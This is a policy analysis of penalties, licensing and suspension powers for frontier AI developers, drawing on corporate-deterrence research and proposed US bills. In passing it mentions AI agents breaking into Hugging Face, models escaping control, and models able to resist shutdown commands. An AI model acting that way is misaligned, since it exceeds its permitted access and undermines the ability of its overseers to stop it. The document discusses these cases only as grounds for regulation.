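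Better detection can only partly make up for a low cap on fines, because the probability of punishment cannot go above 100%. If the cap were $1 million and the company lost nothing else, even certain punishment would not deter a violation worth more than $1 million to it, unless a court counted it as many separate violations.

The probability of getting caught varies widely from one violation to another. Coffee contrasted price-fixing, which involves several companies and many potential witnesses, with safety violations inside a single firm. Victims of an unsafe product often don't know about the danger. A developer that skips an internal test is similarly hard to catch, at least until an employee talks or something goes wrong. A developer that publicly defies an order to withdraw a model is certain to get caught, although it may still hope to win in court.

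### What fines would mean for Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That is about $185 million a day, so a $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation of California's law, equals about eight minutes of revenue.

The European Union's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover looks much more serious. For a company with steady sales, that is about 11 days' revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, it would be about $2 billion.

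However, the AI Act bases the ceiling on turnover in the preceding financial year, and Anthropic's sales have grown rapidly. Financial Express reports that the company had about 5,300 employees and just over $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the 12 months to September 2026, which implies a total of around $35 billion. Since $33.2 billion of this came in the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic must have earned roughly $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Adding the $2.5 billion from the first nine months of 2025 gives between $4 billion and $5 billion for that year. A 3% fine imposed in December 2026 would therefore be at most about $150 million, which is less than one day's revenue at the recent rate. The ceiling will rise relative to current revenue if Anthropic's growth slows.

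Under the proposed US FRONTIER Act, a company that disobeyed an emergency order, for instance by continuing to sell a model the government had told it to withdraw, would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). The maximum for one violation is about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue, so the penalty could look like a 5% tax on disobedience, which a determined company might pay.

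### Profit from the violation is the right comparison

Revenue indicates a company's size, but it is a poor guide to what the company gains by breaking the law. Anthropic would keep much of its revenue if it obeyed the order, and it has to spend heavily to earn the rest.

The gain from a violation is the difference between a company's profit if it disobeys and its profit if it complies, so overall profit is not the right measure either. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) gives Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the quarter as $2.5 billion, or about $27 million a day. The $10 million penalty would take more than a third of one day's income. But the adjusted figure leaves out some costs. With those included, the company made an operating loss of $567 million, but a company making a loss can still gain from a violation.

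To estimate that difference, suppose the model under the order brings in 30% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $55 million a day, and that customers would move half of this spending to Anthropic's other models if it were withdrawn. Complying would then cost Anthropic about $28 million a day in sales, but it would also free the computers used for those sales. The Tribune puts computing and infrastructure expenses at $9.9 billion for the quarter, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue. If Anthropic could save or reuse computing at that rate, it would recover about $16 million a day, so it would gain only about $12 million a day by defying the order.

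On these assumptions, a penalty of 5% of revenue would cancel more than four-fifths of the gain. The government would certainly notice the violation, so p is close to 1 once the courts have upheld the order. Other losses of just over $2 million a day would then make compliance the better choice. The company could easily lose that much from business customers reluctant to build on an illegal service.

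The result depends on whether the computers would sit idle if Anthropic complied. The company has signed long contracts for much of its computing, and if it had to pay for idle machines, it would gain the full $28 million a day by defying. The fine would then offset only about a third of that gain. But Anthropic told investors that customer demand exceeded its available computing, so it could probably put most of the machines to other uses.

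### The gain from a lead

A developer that releases a model early can gain more than a month's profit. Customers who adopt it may stay and spend more. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's "net revenue retention" was about 900% in September 2026, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. That rate of growth cannot last long, but a developer that expects even a fraction of it will put a much higher value on reaching customers before its rivals do. A lead may also attract investors and give the company a better model to use in building the next one.

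If skipping a safety requirement gave Anthropic a lead that added 1% to its value, the company would gain about $11 billion at the price of its first share sale. A $2 billion fine would not outweigh that gain, even if the company were sure to be fined. If the authorities punished only one such violation in ten, the fine would have to be about $110 billion. That is most of the cash and investments the company held in September, so the deterrence trap would apply even to one of the richest companies in the world.

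The 1% is only an illustration, and nobody can measure the value of a month's lead with much confidence. A lead is so valuable because of investors' expectations, which punishment could lower. If that reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, the loss would offset the whole gain. But the company can be sure of the early release, whereas the punishment is only a possibility.

### Why managers may not do what the fine intends

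A fine falls mainly on a company's shareholders, who may not be the people who decided to risk it. Coffee described a manager whose company would face a 40% risk of getting caught if he broke the law. That risk may be far too high for the company, but the manager may still prefer to take it if obeying the law would leave him with a 50% chance of losing his job for missing a profit target.

Managers may not weigh the odds carefully. In experiments that Coffee cites, businesspeople made riskier decisions in small groups than alone. He thought this was most plausibly because groups become too optimistic, which would lead them to underestimate p. He also argued that employees are most loyal to the people they work with directly, so engineers devoted to a project may suppress bad news about its safety. Ford paid $7 million in penalties after its engineers tampered with cars undergoing federal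 emissions tests. Coffee doubted that senior management had approved the tampering, if only because it could not have gone unnoticed for long.

Coffee concluded that most corporate crime takes place in lower and middle management. His evidence came largely from conglomerates whose head offices set profit targets for distant divisions. A frontier developer with 5,300 employees is probably more centralised, and its top executives presumably decide when to release a major model. But someone much more junior may decide whether to monitor an experiment properly, and that person is unlikely to be thinking about a fine set as a percentage of worldwide turnover.

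The leaders of an AI company may want things other than profit. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down, and wrote that using an extra year or two to make models safer could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). An executive who believes this might take precautions that no fine would justify. But an executive might also believe that the world will be safer if their own company, rather than a less careful one, builds the most powerful models. A larger fine may do little to change that person's mind, because they want to stay ahead mainly for reasons other than money.

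Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, but at Anthropic they would struggle to restrain such an executive. The Tech Portal reports that the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes and that a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders cannot outvote the co-founders or the trust.

Economists who favour fining companies reply that a large enough penalty will lead a company to discipline its own staff. The company can withhold bonuses, set up internal checks and dismiss people who take illegal risks, and it knows far more about them than a regulator does. Coffee accepted the theory but doubted that it would work well in practice, since employees can hide misconduct from their employer too. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Coffee, 1980) urged the authorities to concentrate on the individual decision-maker, but Coffee's later article argued for pursuing the individual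 and the company together. The economists' reply also depends on the size of the penalty. If a violation can cost a company no more than $1 million, the company has little financial reason to spend $10 million to prevent one.

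## Have fines changed the conduct of large companies?

Fines, including some quite small ones, have changed how companies behave in some industries. The clearest evidence comes from American factories that have to report their pollution every month. There is less evidence for giant technology firms, and it is less encouraging. In several cases, an order to change a product seems to have mattered more than the fine that came with it.

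### The systematic review

In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues pooled 80 results from 58 studies of legal measures against corporate crime. They sorted the measures into laws, punitive sanctions such as fines, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these. Punitive sanctions alone had no statistically significant effect on offending by companies. Regulatory policy had a significant effect in some types of study but not others. Only the combinations had a consistent effect, on both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues therefore recommend a mixture of measures, including regular inspections with some cooperation or education.

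The detailed figures in an earlier review by the same team are less clear evidence that fines don't work. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) measured how strongly each type of measure was associated with lower offending, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ten studies of punitive sanctions on companies averaged 0.083, and six studies of combined measures averaged 0.114. Only the second figure is statistically significant, but both effects are small and their margins of error (-0.02 to 0.18 and 0.01 to 0.22) largely overlap, so it isn't clear that combined measures work better than punishment alone.

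The results for regulatory policy contradict each other. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large deterrent effect, while 18 that looked for correlations found slightly more offending where regulation was heavier, though this could be chance. One likely reason is that regulators inspect companies they already suspect, so inspections and violations are correlated even if inspections reduce violations. Simpson and colleagues also found that less rigorous studies tended to report stronger deterrence. The criminologist John Braithwaite, whose theory of regulation the 2016 review draws on, praised it as diligent in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) but noted limits to most of its tests.

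### Small fines on paper mills

Studies of a single industry can separate these effects better. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which had to file monthly reports of their discharges into rivers. Between 1988 and 1996 the mills committed 423 violations of the limits on two common pollutants. Regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

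Even so, one additional fine reduced violations across the whole state by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills that had only seen a neighbour punished improved almost as much as the mill that was fined. In the second year the reduction shrank to roughly 27%, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Formal warnings and orders without a financial penalty had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine did, but regulators already inspected each mill about once a year, so this doesn't show that inspections were unnecessary.

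The mills probably came to see punishment as more likely once the regulator had shown it was willing to impose fines. The size of the fine seems to have mattered less. Shimshack and Ward estimate that a 10% larger fine would reduce violations by only about 1%, although 24 fines are too few to measure this well. If AI companies react in the same way, an early fine under California's SB 53 could deter more by showing that the state is willing to enforce the law than by costing a company $1 million.

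There are reasons to doubt that such small fines would deter AI developers. A mill presumably saves a modest sum by exceeding its limit for a month, whereas a developer might gain billions from an early release. Regulators also learned of violations from the mills' own reports, and anyone who falsified a report risked jail. A state that relies on a developer's account of its own safety tests would need some comparable reason to believe it.

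*When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) studied air pollution at 116 paper mills from 1979 to 1990. Mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections but more to other enforcement actions, which include more than fines. This is some evidence that large companies don't ignore penalties, but even the largest paper company of the 1980s was far smaller than Alphabet.

### Penalties that rise with each offence

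A regulator can start with a small penalty and increase it if the company offends again. The US Environmental Protection Agency does this for air pollution by designating the worst offenders "high priority violators", who face more inspections and higher fines. A 2018 draft of *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer) describes a Texas oil refinery that received this status in 2011 after a closed valve caused a leak. When it had another minor release in 2012, the regulator doubled the fine. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control, and the regulator restored its normal status in 2013.

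The draft uses more than 2.3 million quarterly records from industrial plants between 2007 and 2013 to model when a plant will pay for cleaner equipment. In the published version, Blundell and colleagues estimate that if penalties did not escalate, pollution damage would rise by 164% with total fines unchanged. Keeping damage at its existing level would require 519% more in fines. Both figures come from simulations of an untried policy, so they depend on the model. The draft also suggests that making penalties escalate more steeply would achieve little.

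Escalation works in the model because it gives a plant a reason to fix the problem after its first offence. New York and Illinois have adopted a weak version for AI, with a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, but even that maximum is too small to matter much to a developer with billions in revenue.

### Losses beyond the fine

A punished company can also lose customers, investors and favourable terms from lenders. The largest estimates come from *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008), which examined all 585 American enforcement actions for false accounting between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value as news of the misconduct came out.

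Karpoff and colleagues divided this loss into three parts. About a quarter was the price returning to what it would have been with honest accounts. Expected legal penalties made up less than 9%. They attribute the remaining two-thirds, more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, to lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would now deal with the company on worse terms. Because they calculated the reputational loss by subtracting the other two parts from the total, it may include the effect of other bad news that reached investors at the same time. The study also covers only companies that were caught, and a company that expects to get away with fraud has less reason to worry about its reputation.

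American investigations usually produce years of announcements and lawsuits, which makes it hard to tell what moved the share price. British financial regulators used to announce a case only after they had finished it and set the penalty. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) used this to isolate the effect of a single announcement on the share price. It started with 341 cases from 2001 to early 2011 and kept the 40 that involved listed companies and had no leaks or other confounding news.

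On average, the loss of reputation was nearly nine times the fine, but its size depended heavily on who the victims were. In the 26 cases where a company had harmed its own customers or investors, its shares fell by 2.62% over three days, after adjusting for market movements. In the 14 cases where the victims were outsiders, the shares rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24%. This makes commercial sense, because a bank's customers have a reason to leave if it has sold customers bad products, but may not care much if it was careless about money laundering.

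A 2.62% fall would take about $29 billion off Anthropic's value at its IPO price, far more than any fine under the American state laws. The real figure would probably be lower, since Armour and colleagues found smaller losses at larger firms. A developer might face a loss of this kind if its chatbot harmed its users. But if its model helped a stranger attack a hospital, the victims might never have been its customers, and the loss of reputation might be close to zero. The fine would then have to provide almost all of the deterrence. In a VoxEU column, Armour, Mayer and Polo similarly argue that penalties in finance should be much greater when the victims are third parties.

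Harm to outsiders may still frighten an AI company's customers more than it would frighten a bank's. A business that reads about agents breaking into Hugging Face could reasonably wonder what those agents would do on its own network. The 14 British cases also involved fairly technical breaches, such as failures to report transactions and weak checks on money laundering, so they don't show how investors would react to a company whose product had killed people.

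### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about their control over their personal information (FTC, 2019). The FTC called the penalty a record. Facebook had $16.6 billion in revenue in the quarter it reported that month, according to Fox Business' *Facebook investors shrug off $5B fine, as critics blast FTC*, so the penalty was worth about 27 days' sales.

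When news of the settlement first leaked, Facebook's shares rose by 1.81%, which added $10.4 billion to its value, according to TechSpot's *Facebook's $5 billion fine adds $10 billion to company's value*. Share prices respond to surprises, so the rise shows only that investors had feared something worse. It doesn't prove that the fine was painless, though people often cite it as proof. The FTC had reportedly considered penalties in the tens of billions. Investors may also have worried about restrictions on the business, and MIT Technology Review attributed the rise to the settlement not changing how Facebook collected and shared data.

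The settlement order required an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and made the company's executives accountable for privacy decisions. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the settlement, complained that it contained "no real restraints on Facebook's business model", Firstpost reported. The majority replied in *In re Facebook, Inc* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) that the penalty and the order were far more than the FTC could have expected to win after years in court.

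Facebook was already under an order when the misconduct took place. A 2012 settlement had barred it from misrepresenting its privacy controls and required it to have a reasonable privacy programme, and the $5 billion fine was for violating that settlement. So an order can also fail to change conduct, at least when seven years pass before the company is fined for violating it. Because the new order and the fine were imposed together, Facebook's later conduct cannot show which had more influence.

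### European fines on technology companies

The European Commission has fined Google far more than it has fined Apple or Meta. In 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own shopping service more prominently than rival services in search results. Later fines included €4.125 billion over the Android operating system and €2.95 billion over advertising technology, according to Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches*.

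In July 2026 the Commission fined Google another €460 million for favouring its own services in search, including shopping, and €430 million for restrictions on its app store. This brought Google's fines from the Commission to €10.38 billion over nearly two decades, according to Khaleej Times' *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine* (2026). At its recent rate, Alphabet earns that total in operating income in about four weeks.

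The 2017 fine evidently did not stop Google from favouring its own services. The second case differed in applying the Digital Markets Act, a newer law that bans the practice outright. Google had also redesigned its results to make comparison sites more prominent (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*). But if the €2.42 billion fine had thoroughly deterred Google, the company would presumably have been more cautious about favouring its own services.

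The 2026 decision gave Google 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover, Taştan Sevinç (2026) reports in *EU Commission fines Google $1.02B over Digital Markets Act breaches*. Google had begun testing changes to its search results and app store terms before the Commission announced the fine, so the payment itself cannot have caused them, though the prospect of a larger one may have helped. Google's president of global affairs complained about having to remove features such as live hotel prices, which suggests that Google minded the required changes at least as much as the fine.

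The European Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion in 2024 for preventing music streaming apps from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. A year later it fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act for restricting what developers in general could tell their customers. Apple changed its European terms in June 2025, on the last day before it risked periodic penalties, and introduced new fees at the same time.

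Meta received a €200 million fine in 2025 for making users choose between paying for a subscription and accepting fully personalised advertising. It later agreed to offer a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026. In 2023, Irish regulators fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States and ordered it to stop the transfers. Meta never had to stop, because a new agreement between the EU and the United States made them lawful before the deadline. The €120 million fine on X also came with deadlines for proposing changes, including to its blue check marks, which the Commission considered deceptive.

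These cases suggest why an order backed by daily penalties may have more effect than the fine issued with it. Once a company has paid for its past conduct, continuing is as profitable as before unless it expects another fine. A penalty that grows every day makes continuing more expensive, and the company can't hope to escape notice. The EU's periodic penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover, which is close to the share of Anthropic's turnover that the proposed FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day would take. Apple's last-minute change is modest evidence that a very rich company will obey when it faces a penalty of that size, although Apple may also have feared larger fines later.

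Orders still need to be backed by financial penalties. The paper mills ignored formal orders that carried no fine, and Facebook allegedly broke one for years. Politics can also weaken the threat of penalties. President Trump has threatened tariffs over European action against American technology companies, and Kirkwood notes reports that the Commission delayed the 2026 decision out of concern about his reaction. EU officials denied that trade tensions affected the timing.

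### Rare disasters

All of these studies depend on offences that happen often enough to count. Suppose ten AI developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a new fine cuts that to 0.5%. The chance of a decade with no catastrophe would be 37% without the fine and 61% with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the fine had worked, even though it had halved the risk.

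The paper mills could also learn from seeing a neighbour fined, and the Texas refinery had time to improve between its first offence and its third. If an AI developer's first serious violation is a catastrophe, there may be no second offence to deter. Most of the mills' violations also resulted from choices, such as how well to maintain equipment, while a developer may not know that its model is dangerous.

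Researchers could test whether fines lead developers to report incidents on time or complete the safety tests they have promised, since both happen regularly.

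## How would a licence to develop frontier models be suspended or revoked?

No American law yet requires a licence to develop frontier models, so procedures for suspending or revoking one exist only in proposals. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for months at a time. The bill would not license developers, but most of its procedure would work equally well for suspending a licence. The proposals for permanent revocation are much less detailed.

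### Who would need permission?

In *A Narrow Path* (2024), the campaign group ControlAI proposed separate licences for training a powerful model and for operating a large data centre, with requirements that depend on the computing power involved. A regulator could then stop a training run by acting against either the developer or the owner of the machines.

*Certified Safe* would require developers to get approval before training a model and again before releasing it, a system lawyers call approval regulation. At each stage the developer must show that it is safe to proceed, and a regulator that isn't satisfied can withhold the next approval. The regulator would need to revoke an approval only if an approved model later proved dangerous or the developer broke a condition.

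The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model it releases; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor each year to check that it follows the framework |
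| Very large | Over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a government-licensed assessor to judge, at least every six months, whether its precautions are adequate |

A company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test, so one that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would avoid this problem by covering companies with either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026).

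Large developers could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without registering. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, which Anthropic earns in revenue every five seconds. Most other violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a new violation. A very large developer that went a month without an assessor could therefore owe $30 million, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's monthly revenue.

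The only licence in the bill belongs to the assessor, so the developer of a dangerous model would have no licence to revoke. The government would have to revoke the assessor's licence if, for example, the assessor lost its independence from the AI industry or approved precautions that turned out to be inadequate.

### From a warning to revocation

A development licence would come with conditions, such as running particular tests, guarding the model against theft, reporting accidents and admitting inspectors. A regulator might suspend or revoke the licence if the developer broke one of these conditions or lied in its application. It might also do so when nobody had done anything wrong, for instance if outside researchers discovered that an approved model could help people make a biological weapon.

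The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies work, would normally require the regulator to give the developer written notice and a chance to comply before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke its licence. The regulator could skip this step if the violation was wilful or if public health, interest or safety required faster action. An ordinary case might move from a warning to extra conditions, then suspension and finally revocation. If the regulator believed a model was about to cause a disaster, it could start with suspension.

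The table shows what each step would probably mean if development and deployment needed separate licences.

| Step | Training run | Stored weights | Models already deployed | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, with time to comply | Continues | Stay with the developer | Continue | Notice nothing |
| Extra conditions | Continues, perhaps with an inspector watching | Stay, perhaps under tighter security | Continue, perhaps without some features | Some may lose access |
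| Suspension of the development licence | Stops, but can resume later | Stay, but the developer cannot train them further | Continue | Wait longer for the next model |
| Suspension of one model's deployment licence | Continues | Stay, and staff may still use them | That model goes offline | Switch to another model or wait |
| Revocation of both licences | Ends | The law has to say who keeps or deletes them | All go offline | Move to another company |

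Suspending a development licence would halt a training run without destroying it. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one, so the company would mainly lose time and the money spent on any idle machines. Its existing models would stay on sale unless the regulator also suspended the deployment licence or, under the law, losing one licence meant losing both.

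The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to deal with because a company that lost its licence would still have them in a computer file. Thieves could steal the file, and employees could run the model in secret. A regulator could order the company to delete the file or lock it away under supervision, but would struggle to prove that no copy remained.

When the danger was modest, a regulator might allow a transition period so that customers could switch to another model. A hospital that had built its records system on the model, for example, might need weeks.

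After revocation, a developer would presumably have to apply again from the beginning. It could also appeal, and if the appeal delays the order, a rich developer can keep selling its model for as long as its lawyers can prolong the case. In American aviation, the holder of a certificate can normally keep using it during an appeal, unless the regulator declares an emergency.

### Suspension under the FRONTIER Act

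The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in California's SB 53. The harm would have to come from the model helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

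The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", so a Secretary could argue that a risk is present today even if the disaster might be years away, though a court might not agree.

This test does not depend on the developer's conduct, so a company could lose its model over a danger it had done its best to prevent. Carelessness would bring only the ordinary fines unless the developer's models threatened a catastrophe. The power is therefore better suited to incapacitation than to punishment, although it could still deter carelessness if careless developers were more likely to produce dangerous models.

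The duty to report incidents is much broader than the power to act on them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. One of the three is loss of control of a model, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, which California's law did not require it to report. But the Secretary could have suspended the models only after finding that they threatened something far worse than that attack.

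A case might start with a referral from the assessor, which would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary after concluding that a developer's model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could also act without a referral. Before issuing an order, the Secretary would normally have to notify the developer, hear its side and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent for that, the Secretary could issue the order first and promptly afterwards give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

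The first order would be provisional and last at most 45 days. It would need only a preliminary judgement that the risk existed, and would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to show its evidence and justify the order. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would conduct the hearing, so the developer would be asking the authority that issued the order to withdraw it.

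To keep the model suspended for longer, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed, with a written finding and the facts supporting it. A final order would last 90 days. Suppose a developer received a provisional order on 1 March and asked for a hearing on 11 March. The Secretary would have until 10 April to decide and until 15 April to issue a final order. If the final order were issued on 15 April, it could run until 14 July, making the model unavailable for 135 days in total.

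Withdrawing a model could cost a developer much more than the ordinary fines. On the illustrative figures used earlier, if the model brought in 30% of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose about $12 million a day in profit, or $1.6 billion over 135 days.

The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. A model could in principle stay off the market for years. This would still differ from revocation, because the government would have to justify the suspension again at least every 90 days, and the company could go on selling any models the order did not cover.

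Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could lose its best-selling model for 45 days before any court considered the evidence, and if the Secretary then let the order lapse, the developer might never get a ruling. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the suspension would continue unless the court paused it. The court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a standard that usually favours the government on technical questions.

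Each suspension order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would have to lift the suspension once the developer met those conditions or the risk had passed, and would have 14 days to respond if the developer applied to have it lifted.

### What the order would cover

An order could be much narrower than a shutdown. The Secretary might block anonymous customers, forbid particular uses, or let the model run only with a specified safeguard. The bill's definition of deployment excludes sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation. Safety researchers could therefore keep testing a model that had been withdrawn from the market, unless the order also stopped its development.

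Under the FRONTIER Act, an order against a model also covers any modified version, including one that the developer has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. Otherwise, the developer could retrain the model slightly and sell it under a new name. The order also covers new models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs or weights, but only those developed after the order arrived. If the developer had already trained a successor on the suspended model's outputs, it could keep using the successor until the Secretary named that model as well.

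The order would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who bought the business, so the developer could not avoid it by selling the model to a sister company. It would also bind anyone who knew of the order and helped the developer break it. It probably would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the model.

Disobeying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. On the earlier figures, Anthropic might gain slightly more than that by carrying on. But the bill would also require a court to order a company to comply if the Attorney General showed that it had violated an order or was about to. The company could not use that case to dispute the final order's validity. If it still refused, it would be in contempt of court, and judges can increase the fines for contempt until a company complies. Wilful violations would also be a crime.

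The bill would make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Trump administration used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models from the public, and that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company in that position would have had deadlines and a hearing. However, the government could still use other laws if it gave a different reason for its action.

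### Who should decide first?

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act before the courts review the decision, whereas Anthropic would put court review first. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described this position as going far beyond what Washington was seriously considering. According to The Next Web, however, a confidential draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

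There is a good case for involving a judge. The President can fire the Secretary of Commerce, who might therefore suspend a model to punish a company that had annoyed the White House. A court is harder to pressure. Involving one need not cause a long delay, because American judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours when the evidence is strong.

The more important difference may be who decides how dangerous the model is. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary decides, and a judge later reviews only whether the decision was lawful and reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade the judge that the model is dangerous, perhaps using the results of technical tests that experts dispute. The model would stay on sale until the government succeeded. A developer would probably find this threat less credible.

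A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after consulting other officials. It would also require companies to keep the ability to switch off their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, twice the figure in the FRONTIER Act.

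The bill's coverage is narrower, though. It applies only to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The new shutdown power therefore might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before sponsors introduced the bill.

### Dissolving the company

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced a far more severe proposal in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause would not be a penalty, because it would apply to every developer, including those that had broken no rules. After the pause, developers would need to pass the agency's reviews, which might amount to a licence.

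The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, that definition might include models already on sale. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist a shutdown command, from other models.

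A company that violated the pause or the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means a government forces it to dissolve. Dissolution goes further than revoking a licence, because it would also end the company's other business, such as Google's search engine. Individuals could also go to prison.

The sponsors' summary has no details on who would order a dissolution, what notice the company would get or where it could appeal. It is also unclear what would happen to the company's ordinary models. When a company dissolves, someone normally sells its assets to pay its creditors, and a frontier developer's weights would be among the most valuable. Unless the law prevented it, another company could buy the weights and hire the same engineers. The FRONTIER Act addresses this, since its orders continue to apply to a model after it is sold.

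### Progress in Congress

None of these proposals is close to becoming law in its present form. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the parts of the wider AI package could be combined for a floor vote in December.

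Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting and audits, but Trahan's revision would let stronger state laws stand. She released a summary on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The reported changes mostly concern state laws, reporting and audits rather than suspension.

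Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will be short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described the Sanders-Casar bill as "forthcoming legislation". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the full text had not yet been released and that it was unclear how much support the bill had. Anthropic's draft is a company's proposal rather than a bill before Congress. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite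 the part that overrides state laws.

### Cutting off the computers

If a regulator did not trust a developer to obey a suspension, it could notify the cloud company that rents chips to the developer. The cloud company could then stop the training run or take the model offline without the developer's cooperation.

The FRONTIER Act's clause on people who knowingly help a developer break an order could probably cover cloud providers, though the Act does not mention them. A provider that kept running a suspended model after learning of the order would risk the same penalty of $10 million a day as the developer. The provider would have much less to gain by disobeying, since it could rent the chips to someone else.

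This works less well against a company such as Google, which owns its data centres and designs many of its own chips, so the regulator has no independent supplier to approach. It is also better at stopping training than at stopping the use of finished models, because running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a small cluster is easier to hide.

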